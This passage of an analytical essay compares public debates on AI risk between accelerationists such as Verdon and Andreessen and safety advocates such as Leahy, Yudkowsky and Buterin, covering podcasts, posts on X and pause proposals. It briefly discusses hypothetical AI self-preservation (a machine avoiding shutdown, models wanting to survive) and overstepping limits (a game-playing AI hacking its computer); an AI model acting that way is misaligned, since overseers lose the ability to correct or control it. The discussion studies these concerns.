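Critics often accuse Verdon of defending a modest claim when challenged and then returning to a much bolder one, a tactic known as motte-and-bailey. Leahy's defender on LessWrong said that Verdon was "equivocating" when he conflated "is" and "ought". Verdon's statements about regulation are a better test of this accusation because he made them within a short time of each other.

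Verdon told Leahy that society should work on policy and institutions, but that it is too early. He makes a bolder claim in AlphaGrowth's transcript from the day after publication, saying that "self-organizing systems are better policymakers than you" and that people should let the free market work. He adds that AI safety research is more dangerous than the market because researchers look for harmful technologies that no customer would ask for.

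These statements don't flatly contradict each other. Verdon's layers of feedback leave a government a few things to adjust, so he could consistently support light rules now and stricter ones later. He also said on the Space that he had no objection in principle to making AI reliable, and that he was "just riffing", so it would be unfair to treat everything he said as his settled view. But "too early" implies that the time will come, and someone who believes that should be able to describe an event that would show it had. The viewer wrote that it would probably be time to slow down if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* instead hacked the computer it was running on. Verdon gave Leahy no such example, and until he does, his position will have the same practical effect as saying the time will never come.

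Leahy did something similar with his dice. He said that a civilisation that "doesn't even try" is "definitely not going to make it". That is hard to dispute, but it describes almost nobody. Verdon said he was willing to try later, so Leahy needed to show that later would be too late. That depends on how quickly AI will become dangerous and how much warning people will get. The two men spent only a few minutes on either question in nearly three hours.

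## How do e/acc leaders fare in long podcast interviews?

How much a guest is challenged in an interview depends on the host. Verdon and Andreessen have both talked for hours with hosts who share their outlook, and each has also faced a host who argued that AI is worth worrying about. They said much the same things in all of these interviews, but the friendly hosts accepted some claims that look much weaker after a follow-up question.

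### Friendly rooms

Days after *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023, Verdon returned to Moment of Zen, where he and Bayeslord had debated Nathan Labenz that March. The host's other show, Upstream, carried an episode with the same guests, and its listing, *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), includes Labenz, who could have pressed Verdon on extinction. The chapter list on Mofibo, an audio service, suggests that nobody spent long on the subject. The group spent about 27 minutes on the unmasking and the history of the anonymous account, just over two on over-centralised AI, and about six on "Decels and the rebellion". Much of the rest was about cryptocurrency and Extropic's chips. The hardest question on the list, why journalists should decide who gets to be anonymous, was one for *Forbes* to answer.

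According to the summary in Nouns News' *Who Is Beff Jezos?*, the AI risk Verdon talked about was that a few companies would end up with the power. He wanted free access to computing as well as free speech. His focus on this is understandable, since he had just lost his anonymity.

Andreessen had an equally comfortable time that June, after publishing his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He told Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Thompson introduces *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* by writing that he generally agrees with his guest on AI, and that his efforts to push him may not satisfy some readers. The investor Joe Lonsdale advertised another 2023 interview by asking what "AI doomsayers" get wrong, a framing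 that left little room to conclude that they were right.

### "Accelerate or die"

The most revealing friendly interview was Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (July 2026). The host, Steve Hsu, is a physicist who has founded several companies. He recorded the interview for a documentary at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where the AI safety community gathers. Hsu complained that the film had become "doomer-ish" and was glad to have some positive energy.

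Hsu put the safety side's case to Verdon, usually as something "the doomers" would say. His hardest question was about people who accept that the universe may tend towards greater intelligence, but don't want humans to disappear and think nothing could make up for their loss. Verdon talked for a while about genes, ideas and the interests of machines, then apologised and asked what the question had been. Hsu said Verdon had addressed it a little.

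Hsu asked about humanity's future more than once, and Verdon answered plainly. He said that people must "accelerate or die", and that humans who keep their present biology will become less and less fit and die out. Others could redesign their genes or merge with machines, he said, and some machines would have no tie to people at all. He was at peace with all of these paths.

The e/acc founders had written in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biology, and Verdon explained to Hsu what that means in practice. He expects unaltered humans to fade away and has no plan to prevent it, though he doesn't want anyone dead. Hsu's friendliness helped listeners, because a guest expecting an attack would probably have said this more carefully.

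The interview also left a weak argument unchallenged. Verdon had praised variance, by which he meant people trying many different technologies and ways of living. Hsu suggested that safety advocates would welcome as much variance as possible if the chance of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because great inventions also come from rare extreme events.

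Start-up investors routinely make that trade. Limited liability caps their losses at the money they put in and leaves their gains unlimited, and the San Francisco start-ups that Verdon cited as proof of the value of variance rely on it. His argument would be stronger if he meant that nobody can tell in advance which AI experiments will end badly. Hsu agreed with him and moved on to another topic.

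### Does fear of doom bring it about?

Verdon's main argument at Lighthaven was that people who fear AI doom are "hyperstitioning" it, meaning that their belief helps to make itself true. He bases this on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that a brain predicts the world and also acts to make the world match its predictions. He argues that people who think about doom all day will therefore steer towards it without meaning to.

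He described several ways this could happen. Researchers who fear a weapon explore designs close to it, as when a laboratory studying dangerous viruses creates one and lets it escape. He thought Anthropic had done something similar by training a model for cyber-attack work, and had brought a clash with the US government on itself. He said prophecies also attract money. In his account, safety writers described human-level AI so vividly that founders saw a product in it, then hired the believers to build it. He also argued that today's models have little interest in surviving, but if later models want to survive, people who talk about bombing data centres will have given them a reason to fight.

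The point about money is the strongest. John Greer, one of the film-makers, raised it himself, saying that Altman has given Yudkowsky some credit for the progress of AI and that people at Lighthaven regret having contributed to it. But this shows only that fear of AI sped up its development. That brought doom closer only if AI is dangerous, which Verdon disputes. If he is right, the doomers helped everyone by speeding AI up.

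Predictions can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. Programmers who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 repaired many of them in time. Verdon relies on this effect. When Hsu asked him for the nightmare version of AI regulation, he said he didn't want to give anyone ideas, then described a world government whose AI manufactures public consent for anything. He evidently thinks warning people about that future makes it less likely. He also said on Manifold that an accelerated civilisation could protect itself from asteroids, and building such a defence requires thinking hard about the danger they pose.

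### The case against a pause

Hsu and Verdon built the argument against a pause together. They argued that a pause would have to cover the whole world, because any country that kept developing AI would dominate those that stopped. That would require an authority with power over every laboratory and, Verdon added, every person in a basement. They argued that such an authority would attract people who want power and would use it to rule everybody else.

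Greer then asked a sharper question than any of Hsu's. If the United States paused, would Verdon want China to pause too or to keep going? To answer, Verdon would have had to either admit that some AI development is worth stopping or accept the Chinese dominance that follows from his own argument. He instead predicted that the two countries would secretly break any deal because AI has too much upside. That may be true, but it didn't answer which outcome he would want.

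The step about basements is the weakest, and Verdon himself had supplied the evidence against it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he worries that Nvidia dominates AI chips, that one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and that only ASML makes the machines for the most advanced ones. He fears that whoever gains control of one of these firms will control the field. Because production is so concentrated, inspectors could also enforce much of a pause at a few factories.

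Verdon's own company might change that. He told Manifold that he was working towards 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. At that efficiency, a training run that now draws 100 megawatts would need 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower, and policing AI training in basements would be as hard as he says.

He had softened his position on regulation and no longer wanted pure decentralisation. He said a government might reasonably control one broad setting for AI, much as the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. But he thought it best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works. Safety advocates cite the same ignorance as a reason to stop building AI, and nobody in the room asked him why it justified delaying regulation but not development.

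### Fridman keeps asking

Lex Fridman was just as warm when he interviewed Verdon in 2023, but he raised the arguments of people who weren't there and usually asked a follow-up. About 35 minutes of the nearly three-hour conversation dealt with the dangers of AI and who would control it. He began by reading four proposals from a paper by Bengio, Hinton and others.

| Proposal | Verdon's answer |
|---|---|
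| Give independent auditors access to AI labs | Auditing firms will appear anyway, because customers want certified products |
| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | The figure is arbitrary, and firms will spend what reliability requires |
| Require safety measures if a model shows dangerous capabilities | None |
| Make companies liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented | He had already said that whoever deploys an AI should be liable |

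Accepting liability is a real concession for an accelerationist. Much of his case also depends on it, since he thinks liable customers will refuse to buy unreliable AI. But limited liability, which makes start-ups possible, also makes lawsuits a poor defence against catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $100 million. It therefore has a reason to spend only a hundredth of what the risk would justify.

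Fridman next cited Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Verdon that AI development resembles evolution but expects natural selection to favour AIs over people. Verdon answered that people choose which AIs to run, as they choose which dogs to breed, a comparison he would repeat after debating Leahy. The comparison holds as long as people make those choices, but Hendrycks fears that companies will hand them to AI because their competitors have.

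The next few minutes are the best in the interview. Fridman said the unintended consequences could be very large, and Verdon said the upside could be too. Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between stopping and going at full speed. Verdon said people in the market would be cautious because they don't put money into things that harm them. Fridman objected that buyers lack information and bad actors manipulate them. Verdon replied that this is why people need free speech.

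After two short questions, the claim that markets are cautious had narrowed to a claim that well-informed markets are cautious. The narrower claim is much more plausible, but free speech can't inform buyers about tests that a company keeps private. Someone would have to see inside the labs to get buyers those results, which was the purpose of the first proposal in Fridman's list.

Verdon declined to give a p(doom). He said that a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future, that evolution has trained people to imagine the frightening ones, and that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. He is right that many people make up their numbers. But he had said earlier that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, and he soon added that tyranny through concentrated AI was much likelier than anything the doomers describe. Chaos rules out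 detailed forecasts but still allows rough odds. For example, a particular day next July in Montreal will almost certainly be warmer than in January, even though nobody can forecast that day's weather.

Verdon also asks doomers to name each step on the way to disaster and put a probability on it. This method assesses only one route, although he had just said that an estimate must account for all possible futures. A route with five steps, each with a 50% chance, has only a 3% chance of happening, but if there are 20 independent routes like that, the chance that at least one happens is 47%.

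Fridman's hardest question was whether an artificial general intelligence could itself become the tyrant Verdon feared. Verdon replied that putting one mind in charge of everything has never worked best. He said a chief executive with 10,000 direct reports would struggle, even if it were an AI, which is why companies have layers of management. Fridman said Verdon was mostly describing human systems, and that he hoped AI wouldn't fail in ways unique to it. Verdon answered, "Right." When Fridman said he also hoped rivals would emerge to challenge any monopolist, Verdon listed the AI companies that had. But unlike a human executive, an AI could fill the layers below it with copies of itself, so a company with the structure Verdon admires might consist entirely of one AI.

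### Can an AI have goals of its own?

Sam Harris, a philosopher and podcaster who had long worried about AI, challenged Andreessen more than any other host covered here. Their two-hour episode, *Debating the Future of AI*, is from 28 June 2023. Summify's machine-generated summary of the same name is more reliable for the arguments than for the wording. They agreed that intelligence is good and that a worldwide halt is unlikely.

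Andreessen and Harris disagreed about whether an AI could ever want anything. Andreessen thought the idea that it might decide to kill people was a category error, because living things evolved to want to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build and control. Harris replied that a general intelligence would have some autonomy and could form goals that nobody foresaw. He said it could kill people without hating them, as builders kill insects when they clear a site.

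Andreessen was denying that AI has felt desires, but Harris's argument requires only the kind of goal a thermostat has, in a system capable enough to do damage. A thermostat set to 20°C has no feelings about temperature, yet it works towards 20°C and turns on the heating if an open window cools the room. A machine with that kind of goal already has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it evolved, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. Harris had the stronger argument in this exchange, although he would still have to show that the goals would be bad and that people couldn't correct them.

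Andreessen was also reassured by how language models answer ethical questions, which he thought reflects what humanity has written. This fits badly with his argument that a model is only a tool. The answers matter only if they guide what the model does, and in that case it has something like goals. Harris mentioned a chatbot that had advised a user to leave his wife.

Verdon is closer to Harris than to Andreessen on this point, since he accepts that future machines might want to persist. Andreessen's view hasn't changed much. Two years later he was still explaining why AI is best understood as code, according to the description of a podcast his firm posted, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). The following month, on Harris's podcast Making Sense, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued the opposite view, that an AI will seek survival and resources even if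 nobody programs it to (*Can We Survive AI?*, 2025).

### Verdon in *The AI Doc*

Verdon appears as one of the optimists in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary released in cinemas in 2026. Sam Harris discussed the film with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. The film-makers edited the documentary from separate interviews, which is a fair way to introduce a dozen people to an audience unfamiliar with them but can't show how any of them responds to an objection.

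Fridman's listeners heard Verdon face the objection that buyers get fooled, and they could judge his answer about free speech. If an editor had instead cut from his line about the cautious market to an economist making that objection, viewers might have concluded that he had no answer. With the clips reversed, he would have seemed to have the last word. Hsu's documentary will have the same limits as such an edit, but Hsu has published the full interview with Verdon, so anyone can check what the editors leave out.

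### What the extra hours are good for

The shows' episode pages don't list download figures for these interviews, and the available reactions are anecdotal. One viewer, quoted in Upcarta's *Guillaume Verdon* (2023), called the Fridman episode one of the best interviews he had ever watched. He didn't mention AI risk, but he was delighted that somebody had finally brought up Jeremy England's theory of life, which he had read about in 2014.

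His reaction shows that a long interview gives a speaker time to present a whole philosophy and to be likeable while doing it. It also lets a speaker make claims faster than the host can examine them. In one answer to Hsu, Verdon went from the meaning of suffering to human genetics, open-source software and wars between rival AIs. "I just blasted through a bunch of arguments," he admitted, and offered to go back. Hsu said they should unpack them, and then asked again about human survival.

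Long interviews let listeners check whether a speaker's claims are consistent. Verdon's remarks about chip factories undercut his case against a pause, and his confidence in physics undercuts his refusal to estimate risk. Neither host pointed this out, and it is much easier to notice when reading a transcript than when listening. The interviews also don't include a reply from the other side. Hsu has interviewed safety advocates too, including the researcher Jesse Hoogland in Manifold's *AI DOOM* (2026) and, according to TuneIn's *Manifold* listing, Jaan Tallinn in May 2026. Regular listeners have therefore heard both sides, but months apart and without either having to answer the other.

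## How do exchanges on X differ from the staged debates?

An opponent can answer a post on X within minutes, which is one advantage over a long interview, but nobody has to stay to read the answer. This matters a lot when the accusation is serious. Accelerationists on X have repeatedly accused AI safety advocates of wanting violence, based on a remark Leahy made to Verdon in their 2024 debate and a sentence Yudkowsky published in *TIME* in 2023.

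### Did Leahy call for violence?

Leahy made the remark while arguing that competition is bearable only because people have agreed not to kill each other. He gave a headshot as an example of what the rules forbid. Philosophers call such an agreement a social contract, in which everyone gives up private violence and the state uses or threatens force against anyone who breaks it.

Verdon told Leahy at the time that this was a poor way to make the point, but he didn't act as if he had been threatened. Both men said afterwards that the discussion was good. They also did one of MLST's bonus interviews together.

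On X, Verdon then described Leahy as grandstanding. He invited Yudkowsky to debate him but also went back to posting memes. Quoting a post from AI Safety Memes, an account on the safety side, he said that Leahy had called for violence, and he kept calling his opponents future terrorists.

The context doesn't support this accusation, since a rule against shooting people is the opposite of a proposal to shoot them. Verdon had some reason to dislike the image, because *Forbes* had revealed his identity only two months earlier, and Leahy could easily have chosen another example. A more thoughtful version of the accusation is that all laws rest on force, so anyone who wants AI laws wants force used on those who break them. That is true, but it is equally true of the legal liability that Verdon had accepted on Fridman's podcast, because a court that awards damages can send officers to collect them.

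Verdon made concessions when he debated Leahy. In the Space the next day, with no Leahy to question him, he was much bolder, and in short posts around the same time he accused Leahy of wanting violence. He had plenty of time to speak in both the debate and the Space, so the length of the format can't explain why he was more careful in the debate. Having an opponent present probably mattered more.

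Verdon's habit of mockery did not come from X, and ridicule was part of e/acc before the movement had a name. In a 2023 Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, he said the founders had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and on what he called the hall monitors who try to control other people's lives.

### What the "airstrikes" article proposed

Yudkowsky's article appeared on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The line people usually remember from it is "Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike." It ends an eight-sentence paragraph that Liron Shapira read aloud in full in a later debate, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* In that paragraph, Yudkowsky calls on governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve, with no exemption for militaries.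 He also wants countries to make agreements that stop the work from moving abroad, and to track every graphics chip sold. If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster anyway, he says, other countries should fear the cluster more than a war.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* later puts preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and says allied nuclear powers should be willing "to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

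As Shapira remembers it, Andreessen and others posted almost immediately that Yudkowsky's article was a call for violence. Some journalists read even more into it. In *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Vice reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. The headline is a blunt but fair summary of his priorities, but his article contains no such threat. He was describing a conventional strike on a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The distortion was therefore not limited to short posts on X, although a story about a nuclear threat was bound to spread well there.

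In a long reply on Twitter, Yudkowsky wrote that every law ultimately depends on force, that honest writers should admit it, and that critics were punishing him for doing so. In his view, ordinary people use the word "violence" for unlawful force and don't apply it to a police officer or a treaty. He also thought a threat has to be explicit to work, because countries have stumbled into wars by leaving others unsure what they would fight over.

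He conceded his critics' main valid point, that bombing a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor. The raid shows that countries sometimes carry out such strikes, but hardly that others accept them as law enforcement, since the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

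Yudkowsky's critics also had a more damaging source than the article. In a spoken interview from the same period, he had imagined a future in which the United States and China had signed a treaty to use nuclear weapons as part of a worldwide ban. When a critic later found the remark, Yudkowsky said he had been thinking aloud, withdrew it and apologised. He had worded his proposal far more carefully in print, so damaging quotations can also come from long conversations.

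### Does the proposal follow from the risk?

One of the more useful objections came from a commenter sympathetic to accelerationism, in the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. The commenter warned of "GPU imperialism", in which powerful countries would use force to decide who may own computers, and thought this worry was probably mainstream within e/acc. But they also said that it all depended on how likely the danger was. They thought nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, but that everyone would join the crusade against thinking machines if it were 50% or more.

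Some rough numbers bear this out. Suppose that an airstrike carries a 5% risk of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. The expected loss is 100 million lives, or 1.25% of the 8 billion now alive. Counting only those people, the strike is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If the total risk from AI is 1%, no strike can do that. If the risk is 50%, a strike that removes a fortieth of it is enough. (Someone who also counts future generations would accept the strike at a much lower risk, and someone who expects a secret cluster to survive it would not.)

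Deciding whether the article is a call for violence doesn't help a reader judge whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

### After the attacks on Altman's house

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco house while his family was inside, and the next day there was a shooting at or near the house. The man accused of throwing the firebomb had apparently been briefly on the Discord server of PauseAI, a campaign group, where he posted a couple of dozen messages and found no support. Andreessen posted something like "checks out", according to Shapira, and accelerationists again brought up the *TIME* article.

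Shapira condemned the attacks, then invited anyone on X to debate whether people like him had ever called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted, and they talked for about an hour.

Alioto said repeatedly that he didn't hold Yudkowsky or Shapira responsible for the attacks, but he objected to what he called violent rhetoric. He pointed out that people work in data centres and that the article makes no exception for civilians, allies or countries that never signed the treaty. If France stayed out and put a lot of graphics chips in Paris, he argued, the signatories would bomb Paris. He also found it odd that Shapira could see how today's chatbots could lead to the end of the world but not how talk of airstrikes could lead to a man with a firebomb.

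Shapira replied that any serious proposal for international law includes an enforcement clause. He pictured all the major AI powers signing, none daring to cheat, and no bombs falling. He argued that a treaty with weak penalties would be useless, because a country that expected to get rich from superintelligence would pay a fine of a billion dollars a year. He compared describing the plan as a call for violence to describing a guard post at a dam as a call to shoot people.

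Alioto read the article more accurately. Shapira kept describing a violator of a treaty the world had voted for, while the article describes a country outside the agreement. When Alioto pressed him, Shapira partly conceded. He said that if only America and China signed and then bombed France, that would not be much of an international treaty, and one could call it excessively violent.

But Alioto could accept much the same policy in vaguer words. Shapira asked what he would think if the article had said "sufficient enforcement" instead of "airstrike", and Alioto said he would have agreed with it and understood it to include possible military action. He had a reasonable case for the vaguer words, since a magazine reaches all kinds of people, some of them unstable. Yudkowsky's case against them is also reasonable, because voters who support "sufficient enforcement" ought to know that it might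 mean bombing somebody.

Alioto's historical example was weaker. He urged safety advocates to be like Carl Sagan, who campaigned peacefully against nuclear weapons, and not like the Weather Underground, a radical group that bombed the US Capitol in 1971. He said both had opposed the same thing, but the group bombed the Capitol to protest the war in Laos.

One exchange near the end of the debate would have gone very differently on X. Shapira mentioned an argument from the writer Sarah Haider and others that anybody who really believed in AI doom would call for violence, or at least condone it. Alioto said this was "an absolutely valid argument". Shapira suspected a misunderstanding and explained that Haider and the others meant attacks like the one on Altman's house. Alioto replied "Absolutely not" and categorically rejected the idea. The misunderstanding took less than a minute to clear up,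 but on X somebody would have screenshotted his first answer.

Shapira also changed his mind about his opponents. He had thought that people who called the article violent were being disingenuous. By his closing statement, he believed they honestly see a huge difference between "airstrike" and "sufficient enforcement", though he still thought they were wrong. He wished Andreessen would also come on the show and defend the claim.

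Some accelerationists on X use a cruder form of Haider's argument and taunt doomers for not being violent. After the attacks, Yudkowsky answered that only a worldwide limit on AI chips would help, and that attacking one executive brings nobody closer to it. He also defended lawful force as predictable, since people can avoid it by obeying the law but can't know what a vigilante will do. Several readers on his own side were uneasy that he spent more time on whether terrorism works than on saying it is wrong. Others noted that governments can be capricious too. His reply still answers the taunt, because a person can think that a danger is enormous and that firebombs would make it worse.

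### When a short question is a good one

In July 2026 roon, a pseudonymous poster who works at OpenAI, asked Verdon on X in a single sentence whether the movement could end anywhere but "the machine god". Leahy took about an hour and a half to reach the same question in the 2024 debate, after discussing leaded petrol and the false vacuum.

roon's question is hard for e/acc because its founders welcome the success of whatever grows and copies itself best. A person takes about 20 years to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained AI model as fast as it can find chips to run it on. If only fitness counts, it is hard to see why people would keep much of a place. Verdon had needed a long Manifold conversation to explain what he thought would replace them, but roon's question was no weaker for being short.

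### "Sellout and traitor"

Safety advocates and their allies can be vicious on X too. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who considers himself an effective altruist but would rather speed AI up than slow it down, reports that a prominent member of the movement publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" there for co-founding an AI start-up. He thought the reaction was cult-like and complained that slowing AI had become a sacred value for people who are supposed to follow evidence.

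This is Barnett's own account, and he does not name the person. An effective altruist might also say that more than a measured disagreement about policy was at stake, because starting an AI company has consequences. But calling him a "traitor" means he broke an allegiance, which doesn't show whether he is wrong.

Barnett has also set out his views at length for other effective altruists, who treated him quite differently. He argued that AIs with their own goals would probably seek legal rights and trade with people, because they would gain more from this than from war. He thought aligning GPT-4 had been fairly easy, and that people could use each aligned model to help align a slightly smarter one. One reader thanked him for keeping such opinions in the conversation. Another disputed the last claim with evidence Barnett could check and respond to, writing that researchers had tried building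 a chain from weak models to strong ones, and that it had not helped at all in training a ChatGPT-style model on human preferences.

### Is the platform to blame?

Critics of arguing on X, many of them safety advocates, say that a short post has no room for the conditions attached to a claim, so "if a country outside the treaty builds one, be willing to bomb it" becomes "bomb the data centres". They also say that X rewards insults more than concessions, because the first people to see a post are mostly its author's followers, who approve of an insult more readily. The platform then shows the popular post to more people, including opponents, who reply with insults of their own. Anyone can also post a few seconds of a three-hour debate, and most people who see the clip will never listen to the rest.

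The cases fit parts of this account. Accelerationists quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes without the seven sentences before it, and Verdon also took Leahy's headshot out of context. Barnett met abuse on X and arguments elsewhere. But people remembered these cases because they were bad, and nobody counts the polite exchanges. Different people also answered Barnett in the two places, and those willing to read a long post may be more patient.

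Longer posts do little to prevent misunderstanding. X has allowed them for years, and Yudkowsky has used them to explain exactly what he meant. Alioto complained about having to dig through "a fifty-thousand-word post on X" to find the subtleties, when "everybody dies" was on the cover of Yudkowsky's book. He was exaggerating the length, but most readers will judge Yudkowsky's position by the book's cover, as he did.

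## What did Guillaume Verdon and Vitalik Buterin disagree about in 2026?

In 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who proposed d/acc, for 98 minutes on a cryptocurrency podcast. Buterin shared Verdon's fear of concentrated power and most of his enthusiasm for technology, and the two agreed about far more than Verdon and Leahy had. They disagreed about how fast AI should arrive.

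The episode, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), came out on 25 March. The general a16z podcast released it again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Neither release gives a recording date. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, moderated with Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, which makes software for AI agents.

The host's parent firm is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital company Marc Andreessen co-founded. It invests in both AI and crypto, and a16z discloses on the April page that it acts in its own financial interest when it invests in crypto projects. The same page lists an episode with Lazzarin called "The Case Against an AI Pause", so the moderator was hardly neutral on one of the main questions. Verdon's company designs AI chips, and Buterin is the best-known figure in Ethereum. None of this makes their arguments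 wrong, but no one in the discussion wanted to stop superintelligence permanently.

Press reports followed Buterin more closely than Verdon. For some of Verdon's answers, the best guide is what he has said elsewhere.

### Why Buterin fears superintelligence

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto a month after it appeared. He agreed that radical new technology could make the future vastly brighter, but he argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that maximising profit would not find the right direction. The "d" in d/acc stands variously for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it stay free without a strong ruler. He wants inventions that do the same for everyone. Superintelligence is his main exception to optimism. Defences would be of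 little use against something far cleverer than the people they protect, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, explains that building superintelligence the wrong way could bring catastrophe or an irreversible loss of human power.

### Can anyone steer?

The debate spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation. Leahy had already challenged Verdon on his physics, asking whether it would favour destroying the universe. Buterin's essay describes dangers behind humanity and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. This suggests a more ordinary problem, which is that e/acc's preferred measure of progress can't distinguish between those paths. Two civilisations that each use 10¹⁶ watts both score exactly 1 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, even if one governs itself and the other lives under a dictator whose AI watches everybody.

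Verdon would dislike the second civilisation as much as Buterin would. He had told Fridman that putting one mind in charge of everything has never worked best, so he would probably reply that such a civilisation wouldn't keep growing. But that claim is about past governments, and Buterin argued in the debate that AI could make future ones different. Coinlive, relaying a post by the crypto news service PANews, reports that he said even the most powerful old dictatorships had weak points and escape routes. With AI, a government might watch everyone, predict what they will do and stop dissent before it forms.

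a16z crypto gives the core question of the episode as whether people can steer acceleration at all. Buterin had answered it the month before. In a February 2026 post summarised in Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he objected to the idea of simply "working on AGI" because it speeds everything up without choosing a direction. He preferred projects such as private AI tools and AI that helps people check software for themselves. Verdon distrusts anyone who offers to choose a direction for others, and he thinks society is too complicated to plan.

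Steering can be modest, though. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin complained that almost nobody installs indoor air filters, even though almost everyone who studies indoor air agrees on filtering it. He thought there were many such measures against disease that needed no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money. A government can pay for filters without predicting how civilisation will develop. Verdon's objection has more force against bans, which can stop something nobody knew they needed, than against subsidies, which waste money if they are mistaken.

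### Would four more years buy safety?

Buterin told Verdon that he was not against AGI but thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. According to Coinlive, he considered a delay of four years worthwhile and one of 400 years unacceptable. He also doubted that humanity could choose to take eight years.

Rough arithmetic shows why someone might accept one delay and refuse the other. If each year of delay means 10 million more deaths, as in the example from the first debates, a four-year delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Each further year adds to the deaths, but a delay can at most remove the whole risk. Someone who puts that risk at 10%, and counts only people now alive, should refuse any delay longer than 80 years, even one that made AI perfectly safe.

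So the argument is about what would improve in the extra four years. Buterin answered that adding computing power doesn't speed up progress that takes account of people and their circumstances. He noted that some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless, and called this an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" typical of America.

Buterin gave a clearer example in 2024, when he asked Wiblin's listeners to imagine that somebody releases an airborne plague that kills 45% of the people it infects, incubates for a long time and spreads from each person to 18 others. Today it would reach every major city before anyone understood what was happening. Buterin wanted routine wastewater checks to catch it early, and clean air in every building to slow it down.

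If filters prevent 80% of infections and a quickly made vaccine prevents 75% of the rest, each patient infects 18 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. An AI could design a better filter in an afternoon, but people would still need years to fit filters in the world's schools and offices. If AI makes such a plague easier to create, it matters a great deal whether the filters are installed before that AI arrives.

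Verdon could use Buterin's own evidence against him. The world had a strong reason to do all this after Covid, but by Buterin's account it lost interest around February 2022, when war in Ukraine took over the news. Vaccine programmes that had been a huge success stalled. Two years passed, and people did little with them. Four years of slower AI might achieve just as little unless somebody uses the time. Buterin evidently knew this, since he told Wiblin that anyone who wants to delay AI has to say what the extra time is for.

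Buterin has a decent answer to how the extra time could be used, because d/acc at least includes a list of things to build. It is less clear how much the time would help with alignment, since researchers could catch up but would probably learn less without more capable models to study. His case for a four-year delay is therefore stronger when the risk is misuse than when it is an AI that turns on its makers.

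Coinlive reports no concession from Verdon on delay, and he was still arguing against a pause on Manifold in July.

### Or would a delay concentrate power?

*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* reports Verdon's view that broad acceleration is the best defense against monopoly, because no company stays ahead for long when many move fast. The article adds a familiar e/acc warning that people who slow down to build safeguards may let less scrupulous rivals overtake them.

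Buterin had made a more detailed argument against pauses two years earlier, when he told Wiblin that enforcing one would probably take something close to a global government. He argued that a company that stopped one step short of a superintelligence that kills everyone would have a product worth trillions of dollars, so only a very strong authority could keep companies well below that level. Like Verdon, he expected others to try to take over that authority, perhaps to ban the genetic improvements in intelligence that Buterin wants to see.

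He also thought that many people who aren't libertarians shared this worry. Many people might accept their own government running the world, he said, but few would accept a major government picked at random. This is a strong argument against a permanent world authority, but he would still slow AI down.

Buterin also expects a race to concentrate power. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. In the worst case, one developer makes a breakthrough and uses it to make all the others first.

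In a simple model of this effect, each developer's capability x grows at the rate dx/dt = x², so a more capable AI improves itself at a faster percentage rate as well as by a larger amount. Capability that starts at x₀ reaches x₀ / (1 − x₀t) at time t. Each row below starts the leader at 2 and compares the developers when the leader reaches 10.

| Kind of growth | Follower starts at | Follower ends at | Leader's final advantage |
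|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 5 | 2 times |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 1.7 | 6 times |
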